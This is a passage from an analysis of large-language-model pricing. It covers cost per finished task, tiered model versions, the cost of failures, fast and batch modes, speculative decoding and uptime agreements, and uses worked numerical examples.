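
Longer sessions come closer to Woolf's estimate. After 400 turns, the saving would be 69%, but by then the history would be about a million tokens long, which is the context limit of many models.

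### What a finished task costs

Most buyers want a finished piece of work and have no interest in tokens as such. If a failed attempt has to be repeated,

cost per finished task = (tokens per attempt × price per token) ÷ chance of success

The average cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, for example, needs four attempts on average. The cost of an attempt includes input, output and cache reads, each at its own price. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.25 per finished task, while one that costs 40 cents per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs $1.60.

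Erol and colleagues (2025) track a measure of this kind, which they call "cost-of-pass". How fast it falls for one kind of work is a poor guide to the rate for another. Gundlach and colleagues cite Erol and colleagues' finding that it fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of maths problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition.

Models differ so much in how many tokens they use per attempt that one with a lower price per token can cost more per attempt. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) tested models on 307 tasks that involve exploring and interacting with an environment, and recorded the average number of tokens each model used. The table combines some of these averages with list prices. The last column assumes that 95% of the input came from the cache.

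| Model | List price, input / output | Input tokens per attempt | Output tokens per attempt | Cost without a cache | Cost with 95% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | 3,144,000 | 30,400 | $13.18 | $1.83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 911,000 | 1,800 | $9.20 | $1.41 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | 2,240,000 | 7,100 | $6.83 | $1.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 1,347,000 | 6,600 | $5.52 | $0.66 |
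| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 / $0.60 | 2,327,000 | 40,300 | $0.37 | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 975,000 | 1,200 | $0.10 | $0.01 |

Kimi K3 is 25% cheaper than Opus 5.5 per input or output token, but an attempt with it costs 24% more without caching and 64% more with caching. Argon has the same list price as Opus but costs more than twice as much per attempt. It even costs more per attempt than Astra, although it would have been cheaper before Google's promotion ended on December 1. These are costs per attempt, so a model that uses more tokens could still be good value if it succeeds more often.

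A new version of a model can also cut the cost of a task at the same price per token. GPT-6.1 Sol used 36% fewer input tokens than GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier at the same input and output prices. Price indexes based on list prices miss these savings.

In *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, a fully correct answer to the same question cost more with models released since July 2026 than with those from before 2026, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. Yet the cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply, because cheaper models could answer questions that had previously needed an expensive one. Getting about 88% of the marks cost less than $3 for 150 answers, and about 95% cost about $8. Reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, cost another $20.

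The lowest available cost of a finished task can change quickly. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), the lowest cost per completed subtask, including failed attempts, fell from $2.36 with GPT-5.6 Sol to $0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, released 55 days later. Zhu studied many models over a longer period and couldn't establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. This is a weak test because Zhu had token counts from only one point in mid-2026 and had to assume that models had used the same number in earlier months.

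### When the formula fails

Dividing by the chance of success works only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of a company's tasks and never on the other half. Its success rate is 50%, so the formula gives two attempts per finished task. But the tasks it can do take one attempt each, and it never finishes the rest, however many times it tries.

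*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, shows how much failed attempts can add to the cost of a finished task. Between 83% and 99% of the spending on each model went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't. Total spending came to $838 per solved task, nearly 90% of it on failures. For Hunyuan hy4, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, the total was $19 per solved task. But a cheap model may solve only the easier tasks, so a company with a difficult job can't assume that Hunyuan would finish it for $19.

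The cost per finished task also depends on when the buyer gives up. A solution found in the third hour cost $708, compared with $90 for one found in the first. A company that stopped every attempt after an hour would finish fewer tasks but pay much less for each.

The formula also leaves out any cost of checking whether an attempt has succeeded, which the buyer pays on every attempt, including the failures. With a $5 check, the two models in the earlier example cost $7.50 and $21.60 per finished task instead of $1.25 and $1.60. Expensive checking therefore makes the model that succeeds more often much better value, even before counting the cost of errors the check misses.

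The model with the lowest cost per success may not be the cheapest for buyers who need a model that succeeds every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at 12.7 cents, but ranked third when total cost was divided by the number of tasks a model completed in all 20 runs. On that second measure, GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. A company that runs the same workflow thousands of times might sensibly choose Astra over Sol.

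## Why one company sells several models at different prices

OpenAI charges 80 times as much for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic charges eight times as much for Claude Fable 5.2 as for Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models cost more to serve, which could explain some or all of these gaps. Some buyers may also pay more for a top model because they have hard tasks on which a correct answer is worth a lot. And top models have fewer close rivals than cheap ones, so competition holds their prices down less.

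A seller can charge a high price for valuable answers only if it has few rivals, because sellers of equally good models would undercut each other if they had spare capacity. But differences in serving cost would create a price gap between tiers even if no seller earned any markup.

### What outsiders can estimate

If serving cost fully explained the price gap between a company's models, the company would earn the same percentage markup on each of them. Developers don't publish costs by model, so outsiders can't check this directly. A high average margin doesn't show that markups differ, because the margin could be equally high on cheap and expensive models.

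Open-weight models allow a rough estimate of whether serving costs explain the price gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion parameters per output token and is priced at $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, close to Luna's $0.50. Astra's price is $40, 67 times that of V4.1 Flash. If serving cost rose in proportion to the parameters in use and both sellers had the same markup, Astra would need to use about 1.1 trillion parameters per token, almost twice V4.1 Flash's total size. That seems unlikely, although OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's size, and smaller batches or longer conversations would also raise its serving cost.

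The value of better answers is harder to estimate because outsiders can measure success rates, but usually only the buyer knows the cost of a failure. If that value explained the price gap between models, customers with expensive failures would stay with the top model when a cheaper one improved, and the rest would switch to the cheaper one.

The number of rivals is the easiest factor to observe. Fourteen hosts sell V4.1 Flash, while only Anthropic and its partners sell Fable. If a lack of rivals keeps the top price high, the price should fall soon after a competitor matches the model, even if serving costs haven't changed. Competition may also be weak for only some kinds of work. In the auction that Rontogiannis and colleagues tested, the winning provider's margin varied with the task and the required quality, so one seller could face strong competition for easy work and very little for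 hard work.

The gap also depends on which models a company chooses to sell. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) lists prices from May, when GPT-5.4 cost 12.5 times as much per input token as GPT-5.4-nano, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost eight times as much as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. By December, the prices of Astra and Luna differed 80-fold, while those of Google's Gemini 4 models differed by less than threefold.

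### Versioning

In their 1998 book *Information Rules*, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian called the practice of selling several versions of one product "versioning." A seller often can't tell which customers would pay more, so it offers versions at different prices and lets customers choose. In 1990, for example, IBM sold a cheaper version of a laser printer that was almost identical to the standard one but printed half as fast, and customers in a hurry paid for the faster one.

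The Main Thread, a newsletter, applies this idea to Claude. Customers who need advanced reasoning choose Opus, and those who need to sort huge numbers of short texts choose Haiku. The newsletter argues that sellers create lower tiers by degrading their best product. That describes IBM's printer better than it describes Haiku, because a small AI model is cheaper to run than a large one. A developer would have a reason to sell a small model even if it didn't want to separate its customers, but it still has to decide how good that model should be and what to charge for it.

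The Decoder reports that Anthropic has sold two versions of the same base model. Fable 5 has stricter safeguards, and only selected partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic separated them for safety, so this isn't versioning in Shapiro and Varian's sense.

Sellers can also vary quality through the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) analyses a provider that sets a token price and a default amount of reasoning. Customers can accept the default, change it or leave. The default affects how much reasoning they use only if they value the convenience of not choosing. Variable reasoning makes tiers harder to keep separate because, as He and colleagues point out, a small model that reasons at length can sometimes replace a large one that reasons briefly.

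### Two buyers and two versions

In 1978, Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen worked out how good a seller should make its cheaper version. Suppose a company can build a model of any quality, measured in points, and that serving a million tokens at quality q costs q²/2 dollars. A law firm and a shop each want a million tokens. Each point of quality is worth $6 to the law firm and $4 to the shop.

If the seller knew which customer was which, it would sell the law firm a six-point model for $36 and the shop a four-point model for $16. Serving them costs $18 and $8, so its profit would be $26. But any customer can buy either model at its API list price. The law firm could pay $16 for the four-point model, which is worth $24 to it, and gain $8. To keep the law firm on the six-point model, the seller has to cut that model's price to $28. Its total profit then falls to $18, the same as it would earn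 by selling only to the law firm.

The company can earn more by making the cheap version worse. The table shows the highest prices it can charge at each quality level of the cheap version, with the top model's quality fixed at six points.

| Quality of cheap version | Price of cheap version | Price of top version | Profit on cheap version | Profit on top version | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
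| Not sold | – | $36 | – | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| 1 point | $4 | $34 | $3.50 | $16.00 | $19.50 |
| 2 points | $8 | $32 | $6.00 | $14.00 | $20.00 |
| 3 points | $12 | $30 | $7.50 | $12.00 | $19.50 |
| 4 points | $16 | $28 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $18.00 |

If the seller lowers the cheap version's quality from four points to two, it makes $2 less profit on the shop but $4 more on the law firm, because the law firm is now less tempted by the cheap version. The seller keeps the top version at six points because no customer would pay more than the law firm, so lowering that version's quality would not move anyone to a more expensive one.

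The best quality for the cheap version also depends on the mix of customers. If there are n<sub>H</sub> law firms and n<sub>L</sub> shops, and they value a point at v<sub>H</sub> and v<sub>L</sub>, the seller should design the cheap version as if a point were worth this much to a shop:

v<sub>L</sub> − (n<sub>H</sub> ÷ n<sub>L</sub>) × (v<sub>H</sub> − v<sub>L</sub>)

With equal numbers of shops and law firms, the cheap version gets 4 − 2 = 2 points. With four shops for every law firm, it gets 3.5 points. With two law firms for every shop, it gets zero, and the seller does best without a cheap version.

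In the two-point case, the top version is priced at four times the cheap one but costs nine times as much to serve. Its markup is 44%, compared with 75% on the cheap version, although its markup in dollars is larger. A wide price gap is therefore not evidence that the top model has the larger percentage markup, even when the seller has no rivals.

Now suppose independent hosts compete with the seller by offering a four-point open-weight model at its cost of $8. The law firm could gain $16 by using it, so the seller can charge at most $20 for the six-point model, for a profit of $2. The seller earns nothing on the shop, so its total profit drops from $20 to $2. It also no longer gains by making its own cheap version worse.

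### Selling tokens instead of versions

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, extended this theory to a single seller whose customers each have many tasks. They assume that more tokens improve the answers, with diminishing returns, and that each kind of token has a constant marginal cost. For one standard form of diminishing returns, they show that a single number can represent how much a customer would pay for better answers, however varied its tasks. The seller can then rank its customers on one scale, as with the law firm and the shop.

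Bergemann and colleagues find that the most profitable price list combines an upfront fee with a price per token. Customers who value answers more choose a higher fee and cheaper tokens. In one example, a customer halfway up the scale of how much customers value answers pays twice the marginal cost of each token. The customer at the top pays marginal cost, so the seller's profit on that customer comes entirely from the fee. This version of their work assumes that the seller has only one base model, so it doesn't directly explain a gap like the one between Astra and Luna.

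A later version of the paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), adds several models and competition between a closed leader and open-source rivals. Competition changes how much computing customers buy and which of them buy at all. The best contract is a spending commitment, in which a customer pays for a budget and spends it on different kinds of tokens priced at marginal cost. Such contracts resemble the commitments that large customers make. Customers who pay list prices without a commitment pay no fee, so the seller has to earn its profit from them on the tokens.

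*Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) analyzes two companies that compete for several kinds of task, with each company charging one price for all tasks. One company sets its price first, and the other sees that price before setting its own. Both know how well the models perform and try to maximize revenue, without considering serving costs. Customers keep trying until they get a good answer, so they compare price divided by success rate. A model that succeeds twice as often can therefore cost at most twice as much.

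In an invented example, the early company charges $1 per prompt. The latecomer's model succeeds three times as often at coding and 1.2 times as often at translation. The latecomer can charge $3 and win only the coding, or $1.20 and win both. With 100 coding prompts and 100 translation prompts, it earns $300 from coding alone or $240 from both, so it leaves translation to its rival. With 300 translation prompts, it would earn $480 from both, so it would choose to win both. Charging less wouldn't help the early company then if the number of prompts doesn't depend on price, because the latecomer would still earn more by lowering its own price and winning both tasks. Mahmood concludes that a company that enters a market early needs a large advantage on at least one kind of task.

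If a failure only means trying again and both models use the same number of tokens, Astra would have to succeed 80 times as often as Luna to be worth its price. That is impossible on any task that Luna completes more than 1.25% of the time. Buyers who choose Astra for such tasks must have another reason, most obviously that a failure costs them more than the price of another attempt.

### When a wrong answer is expensive

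Suppose one model costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, and another costs $2.00 and succeeds 95% of the time. If F is the cost of a failure, a task costs the buyer on average:

cheap model: $0.05 + 0.20 × F

expensive model: $2.00 + 0.05 × F

The two are equal when 0.15 × F = $1.95, which gives F = $13. Above that, the expensive model is the better buy.

| Cost of a failure | Average cost with the cheap model | Average cost with the expensive model |
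|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.05 | $2.00 |
| $5 | $1.05 | $2.25 |
| $13 | $2.65 | $2.65 |
| $50 | $10.05 | $4.50 |
| $500 | $100.05 | $27.00 |

A mistake that wastes eight minutes of a professional's time at $100 an hour costs about $13, which is enough to justify paying 40 times as much per attempt for the better model. A buyer whose failures cost $500 each would pay up to about $75 per attempt for it.

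This assumes that the buyer discovers a failure only after it has caused harm. If a free check caught every failure and a second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, the buyer could rerun the cheap model after a failure. With up to two attempts, the buyer would succeed 96% of the time at an average cost of 6 cents, which is both cheaper and more reliable than using the expensive model. The expensive model is therefore easiest to justify for work that is hard to check, such as legal research.

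Long jobs magnify small differences in accuracy. If a job fails whenever any step fails, and each step succeeds with probability p, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table compares a model that gets 99% of steps right with one that gets 99.9% right.

| Steps in the job | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 1.09 |
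| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 81.9% | 6.1 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 60.6% | 92 |

At 500 steps, the stronger model succeeds 92 times as often. That would justify a price gap as large as the one between Astra and Luna, even if failure had no extra cost. But real agents can correct some of their mistakes. If the weaker model fixed nine out of ten of its errors, it would also get 99.9% of steps right, and its disadvantage would disappear unless the stronger model corrected itself too.

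### Adjacent tiers on demanding work

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. The Decoder reports that it scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, while Opus 4.8 probably cost $5, like Opus 4.7 before it and Opus 5 after it.

Fable's success rate was only 16% higher than Opus's, so if a failure only meant paying for another attempt, Fable was worth at most 16% more, far less than double the price. But if an attempt cost $1 with Opus and $2 with Fable, Fable would be cheaper overall once each failure cost more than about $9. If a job required five such tasks to all succeed, and each task were independent, Fable would finish 33% of the time and Opus 16%, a difference large enough to justify paying twice as much.

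Anthropic says that Fable 5's advantage grows on longer and more complex tasks. In one of its tests, the models could keep notes in files while playing the card game *Slay the Spire*. Anthropic reports that the files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This fits the arithmetic of long jobs, but Anthropic was testing its own products, and results from a card game are weak evidence of how much a company would save.

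Fable 5's advantage over the cheaper tier shrank within months. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, one customer said the new model had nearly Fable 5's intelligence at Opus speed and cost, and placed it just below Fable 5 on CursorBench, a coding test. Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish, but an independent newsletter article, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also called Opus 5 a welcome update for most developers. It found Fable 5 still worth the premium in some cases, because Opus 5 was worse at recalling facts and more likely to make them up. It also cautioned that benchmarks might not fully capture the differences between the models.

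A seller without rivals would avoid offering a model almost as good as its best one for half the price. Anthropic has rivals, so customers who wanted such an alternative to Fable might have found one elsewhere. Anthropic has since released a better top model, Fable 5.2. claudefa.st's *Every Claude Model* reports that it beats Opus 5.5 on most of the benchmarks Anthropic published at launch and again costs twice as much.

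Anthropic's *Models overview* advises customers who are unsure which model to choose to start with Opus 5.5 for most work. It recommends Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and long agent jobs, or when Opus 5.5 still falls short at a higher reasoning effort. This advice supports the view that the premium for Fable 5.2 depends on a minority of hard tasks, because Anthropic would probably recommend its top model more widely if it expected most buyers to benefit. Anthropic may also want to save scarce computing capacity, if Opus needs less of it.

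Anthropic's guidance on which model to start with isn't entirely consistent. Its *Claude models explained* argues for starting with a more capable model and testing cheaper ones later. More capable models often need fewer turns and less thinking, which offsets part of their higher price per token. Starting with a small model also makes it harder to tell whether the model or the customer's setup caused a failure.

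Some buyers see little benefit from the higher tiers. The head of AI at a US finance company with about 2,000 employees told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that Opus was only a few percent better than Sonnet, Anthropic's next tier down. Many developers were using the most expensive models by default, and the company was working on blocking them. Some developers exhausted a $100 limit in three to five working days. The few percent is one manager's estimate, and even if it is right on average, the gain could be much larger on the hardest tasks.

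### Sending easy steps to cheap models

Customers can use expensive models only where they help, rather than blocking them. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends smaller models for routine tasks and larger ones for complex or ambiguous tasks. It advises choosing a more capable model if the current one had all the relevant information and clearly made a real attempt but still failed. If the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests, a higher effort level on the same model may be enough. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also encourages selective use by counting heavier models at a higher rate against customers' usage allowance, as LeadDev reports.

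Dividing work this way sends fewer tokens to the top model but doesn't necessarily lower its price. Suppose a company uses 10 million tokens a day, 2 million of them on hard steps, and a cheap model costs $1 per million. The top model's answers are worth $20 more per million tokens than the cheap model's on the hard steps and nothing extra on the rest. If the company has to use one model for everything, the top model is worth an extra $40 a day, or $4 per million across all 10 million tokens, so the company would pay up to $5 per million. If it can divide the work, it would pay up to $21 per million for the hard steps and send the easy ones to the cheap model.

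Dividing work between a top model and a cheap one can lower or raise the top model's revenue, depending on its price. At $4 per million tokens, a company that used the top model for everything would spend $40 a day on it. Dividing the work would cut that to $8, plus another $8 for the cheap model. At $8 per million, the company would never use the top model for everything, so dividing the work would bring the seller $16 a day that it wouldn't otherwise get. The seller can therefore keep charging a high price for hard steps even if most tokens move to cheap models, until those models can handle the hard steps as well.

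These savings depend on recognizing easy tasks in advance. If the 5-cent and $2.00 models from the earlier example do equally well on easy tasks, sending one to the cheaper model saves $1.95. Sending it a hard task by mistake costs an extra $5.55 on average, because the higher risk of a $50 failure adds $7.50 and the lower price saves only $1.95. Dividing the work therefore saves money only if more than 74% of the tasks sent to the cheaper model are easy.

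## Paying more for speed

A customer can also pay more for the same model to work faster, or less for it to work later. Under the pricing rules on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, a million input tokens cost $5 for work that can wait, $10 at standard speed and $20 in Fast mode. A million output tokens cost $25, $50 and $100. The seller's cost of answering quickly might explain this fourfold range, and so might the amount some customers will pay to avoid waiting. The model's ability and training cost can't explain it, because the model is the same in all three cases.

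### Two kinds of waiting

Time to first token is the wait before an answer starts, while the request queues and the server reads the input. After that, the wait depends on how many tokens per second the model generates. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, the mode generates up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, but the benefit is not mainly in the time to first token.

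Suppose an answer starts after one second and then arrives at 50 tokens a second, or 125 in a fast mode. A 50-token reply takes 2 seconds at the normal speed and 1.4 in fast mode, a difference the customer hardly notices. A 5,000-token program takes 101 seconds at the normal speed and 41 in fast mode. A voice assistant speaks only three or four tokens a second, so its users care about the pause before it starts talking, while a programmer waiting for a finished file cares about tokens per second. Generation speed also affects the pause when a model reasons before answering. Generating 1,000 tokens of reasoning before the first visible word adds 20 seconds at the normal speed and 8 in fast mode.

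A faster model speeds up an agent's work by less than the advertised figure because the agent also spends time running tests and other programs. If an agent generates tokens for six minutes of a ten-minute job, a model 2.5 times as fast shortens the job to 6.4 minutes, and one 14 times as fast shortens it only to 4.4 minutes.

Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging, quick rounds of code changes and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long unattended jobs. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) suggests using its fastest service to diagnose system failures, spot suspicious transactions and answer shoppers before they abandon a purchase. The tasks suggested for faster service all have a deadline or a person waiting for the answer.

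### Batch size and the cost of speed

Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow each customer's answer, and an illustrative example shows by how much. Each step produces one token for every request in the batch. A step takes 20 milliseconds, mostly to read the model's parameters from memory, plus 0.1 milliseconds per request:

step time = 20 ms + 0.1 ms × number of requests

The server costs $24 an hour, as in the earlier serving-cost example, and is always full.

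| Requests in batch | Step time (ms) | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second for the server | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 71.2 | 14 | 7,191 | $0.93 |
| 256 | 45.6 | 22 | 5,614 | $1.19 |
| 128 | 32.8 | 30 | 3,902 | $1.71 |
| 32 | 23.2 | 43 | 1,379 | $4.83 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 48 | 385 | $17.33 |
| 1 | 20.1 | 50 | 50 | $134.00 |

Cutting the batch from 256 requests to 32 roughly doubles each customer's speed and quadruples the cost per token. Cutting it further to one request adds only 15% to the speed and raises the cost per token by another factor of 28. A customer can get at most 50 tokens a second at any batch size, because even an almost empty server needs 20 milliseconds to read the parameters. A seller that normally runs batches of 256 therefore couldn't offer 2.5 times the speed, about 55 tokens a second, just by making its batches smaller.

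### Drafting tokens ahead

Speculative decoding gets around this limit by producing several tokens per step. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. With the right acceptance rule, the answers are as good as those the large model would write alone.

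If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance once the ones before it have passed, the average number of tokens per step is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36

At a 50% chance, the average drops to 1.94. Predictable text, such as routine code, therefore speeds up more than surprising text, which is one reason for sellers to advertise "up to" a certain speed.

Drafting helps most when batches are small. This example assumes that checking four drafted tokens and producing a fifth takes 0.5 milliseconds per request, five times the work without drafting, and it ignores the time spent drafting. With 256 requests, a step takes 148 milliseconds and each customer gets 23 tokens a second, barely more than the 22 without drafting. With 83 requests, each customer gets 55 tokens a second at a cost of $1.47 per million tokens, which is 2.5 times the seller's original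 speed for about 24% more than its original cost.

OpenAI has improved both speculative decoding and the software that runs its models. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a July 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, attributes a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency to better speculative decoding. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ran many of the experiments behind that gain and helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20% by rewriting low-level code.

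### Specialized chips

The 20 milliseconds in the example would shrink if the chips could read the parameters faster. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer and puts the memory on the wafer next to the arithmetic units, so data travels a much shorter distance. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering selected customers Ultrafast, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Appwrite, a software company, noted that OpenAI hadn't published a price.

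Specialized chips soon had competition from ordinary GPUs. By October 1, OpenAI was selling an Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra that ran on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times standard speed, according to Nvidia's blog (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*). OpenAI expanded access to Ultrafast in November, when it released GPT-6.2 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

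Very fast service isn't always expensive. In August 2025, Cerebras sold OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B at over 3,000 tokens a second for 25 cents per million input tokens and 69 cents per million output tokens, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Claude Opus 4 ran at about 56 tokens a second and cost $15 for input and $75 for output. Cerebras made that comparison to promote its service. Because gpt-oss-120B is a small model that any host can run, its low price doesn't show what a frontier model would cost on the same chips.

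### From six times the price to twice

Anthropic's first fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, cost six times the standard price (Willison, *Claude*, February 7, 2026). A launch discount halved that price until February 16. In April, OpenAI offered a Fast mode for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, that ran 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the standard price (Brave New Coin). OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same price multiple for the API. The table compares these with later offers. Its figures for GPT-6 Astra come from DataNorth's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, and those for the newer Claude models come from Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

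| Model and month (2026) | Standard price, input / output | Fast price, input / output | Price multiple | Maximum speed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | 6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5, April | $5 / $30 | $12.50 / $75 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | $5 / $30 | $10 / $60 | 2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | $10 / $50 | $20 / $100 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | 2 | 2.5 |
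| Claude Fable 5.2, November | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | 2 | 2.5 |

Customers may get less than the maximum speed. OpenAI's service target for GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode is more than 80 tokens a second. That is only about 1.5 times the standard speed implied by OpenAI's Ultrafast figures. Part of the Fast mode premium pays for steadier speeds at busy times.

Saving time has become much cheaper. The agent session described earlier, with 100 turns and 50,000 output tokens, costs $4.75 on Opus 5.5 at standard speed and $9.50 in fast mode, assuming that the price of cache reads doubles too. Generating the output takes almost 17 minutes at 50 tokens a second. Fast mode would save ten of those minutes for an extra $4.75, or $28.50 per hour saved. On Opus 4.6 in February, after the launch discount ended, the same saving would have cost about $286 an hour, even without the surcharge for long prompts.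 Fast mode has therefore become worth buying for a company whose programmers cost $100 an hour and do nothing else while they wait.

Fast mode is cheapest when chosen at the start of a session. Anthropic keeps separate caches for the two speeds, so a customer who switches partway through pays the full fast input price for the whole conversation so far. With a 200,000-token history on Fable 5.2, that costs $3.20, compared with 4 cents to reread the history from the standard cache.

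Some customers have to choose between speed and ability. For $8 and $40, a customer can buy either Fable 5.2 at standard speed or the smaller Opus 5.5 at up to 2.5 times its standard speed. This limits how much Anthropic can charge for a fast Fable, because a customer who mostly wants speed can choose a fast Opus at half the price.

### Discounts for work that can wait

OpenAI charges half price for Flex, a slower service, and for batch processing, in which the customer submits a set of requests and collects the answers later. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* also lists batches at half price, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens instead of $3 and $15. For batches on Kimi K3, Doubleword's discount is also 50%, and Moonshot's is 40%.

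Larger batches on the server explain only part of a 50% discount. In the example, doubling the batch from 256 requests to 512 lowers the cost per request by 22%, and no batch size could lower it by more than 44%, because each request adds 0.1 milliseconds to the step. A seller that can choose when to do the work can also use servers that would otherwise be idle at night, when the extra cost is little more than electricity. The discount also attracts customers who wouldn't pay the standard price, while those who need an answer immediately keep paying it.

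### Cost or willingness to pay

Smaller batches raise costs, so at least some of the premium for fast service probably reflects cost. But the way sellers charge suggests they aren't simply passing on the increase. Anthropic and OpenAI double the price of input as well as output, although Anthropic says the speed gain is mainly in output. In the Opus 5.5 session, output makes up only 21% of the bill. If costs were proportional to standard prices and fast mode made output four times as expensive to produce, the total cost would rise by 63%, while the customer's bill would double. The seller would do worse on requests with short inputs and long answers, or if it had to keep many fast servers idle to handle sudden demand.

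The price multiples are also uniform across models with very different standard prices. OpenAI doubles the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and it doubled Astra's price even though Astra's maximum speed-up was smaller than Sol's. Costs are unlikely to double exactly for every model, so the companies seem to be using a simple rule that covers costs on average or that customers will accept.

The extra charge for speed on Opus fell 84% between February and November, from $125 to $20 per million output tokens, while the standard output price fell 20%. General efficiency gains can't explain the difference, since they would lower the cost of both speeds and leave the fast price at six times the standard price.

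Competition may explain why the multiple fell. OpenAI offered a lower multiple in April and reduced it again in July, and Appwrite reports that Anthropic had also lowered its multiple to two by Opus 4.8. Better speculative decoding could also have lowered the multiple by making small batches cheaper to run. Growing demand could have done the same, because a fast service with few customers leaves much of its hardware idle. Anthropic may have priced its first fast mode, an experimental preview, to keep demand low.

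Faster service still costs at least twice the standard price on the newer models in the table. OpenAI's premium hasn't declined steadily either. Its Fast price for the older GPT-4o, $4.25 for input and $17 for output, is only 1.7 times the standard price of $2.50 and $10, though customers may get a smaller speed gain on that model.

Open-weight models give some idea of how more competition might affect the price of speed. Customers choosing among the hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash compared earlier could often get more speed at no extra charge. But those hosts may have had different hardware or numbers of customers, so their prices don't show what it costs one host to speed up the same model. A customer who wants a faster Claude has very few sellers to choose from, because Anthropic's fast mode isn't available even through Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry.

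## Paying more for dependable service and compliance

A company that uses a model to answer its phones will miss calls when the API goes down, however accurate the model is. Dependable service means that the API works nearly all the time, accepts as many requests as the customer needs, gives answers of steady quality and isn't discontinued without notice. Compliance means meeting the laws and contracts that govern the customer's data. Sellers can charge extra for both. Even without charging extra, they can win customers whose requirements rule out cheaper competitors.

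### Uptime and service agreements

In a service-level agreement, the seller promises a minimum uptime, the share of time the service works. According to the Claude API Cookbook, an unofficial guide, Anthropic's enterprise contracts typically promise monthly uptime of 99.5% or 99.9%, and customers who sign up online get no promise. In a 30-day month, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of downtime and 99.9% allows 43 minutes. If an outage costs a company $10,000 an hour, the 99.9% promise is worth up to $28,800 a month more than the 99.5% one.

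A promise of uptime is worth less than the uptime itself, because service agreements usually give the customer a credit toward later bills and don't cover lost business. Suppose the seller promises 99.9% uptime, but the service is down for 3.6 hours and the customer loses $36,000 in business. If the credit is 10% of a $100,000 bill, the customer gets $10,000 off later bills.

A second seller can protect a customer from outages better than a stricter uptime guarantee from one seller. If two sellers are each down 0.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together for about one minute a month. The customer pays for tokens only from the seller it is using, so the main cost is testing and maintaining the backup. This limits how much any one seller can charge for uptime.

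According to the same guide, large contracts usually get a discount of 5% to 25%. If that is right, customers with an uptime guarantee often pay less per token than those without one, because the guarantee and the discount both come with a large spending commitment.

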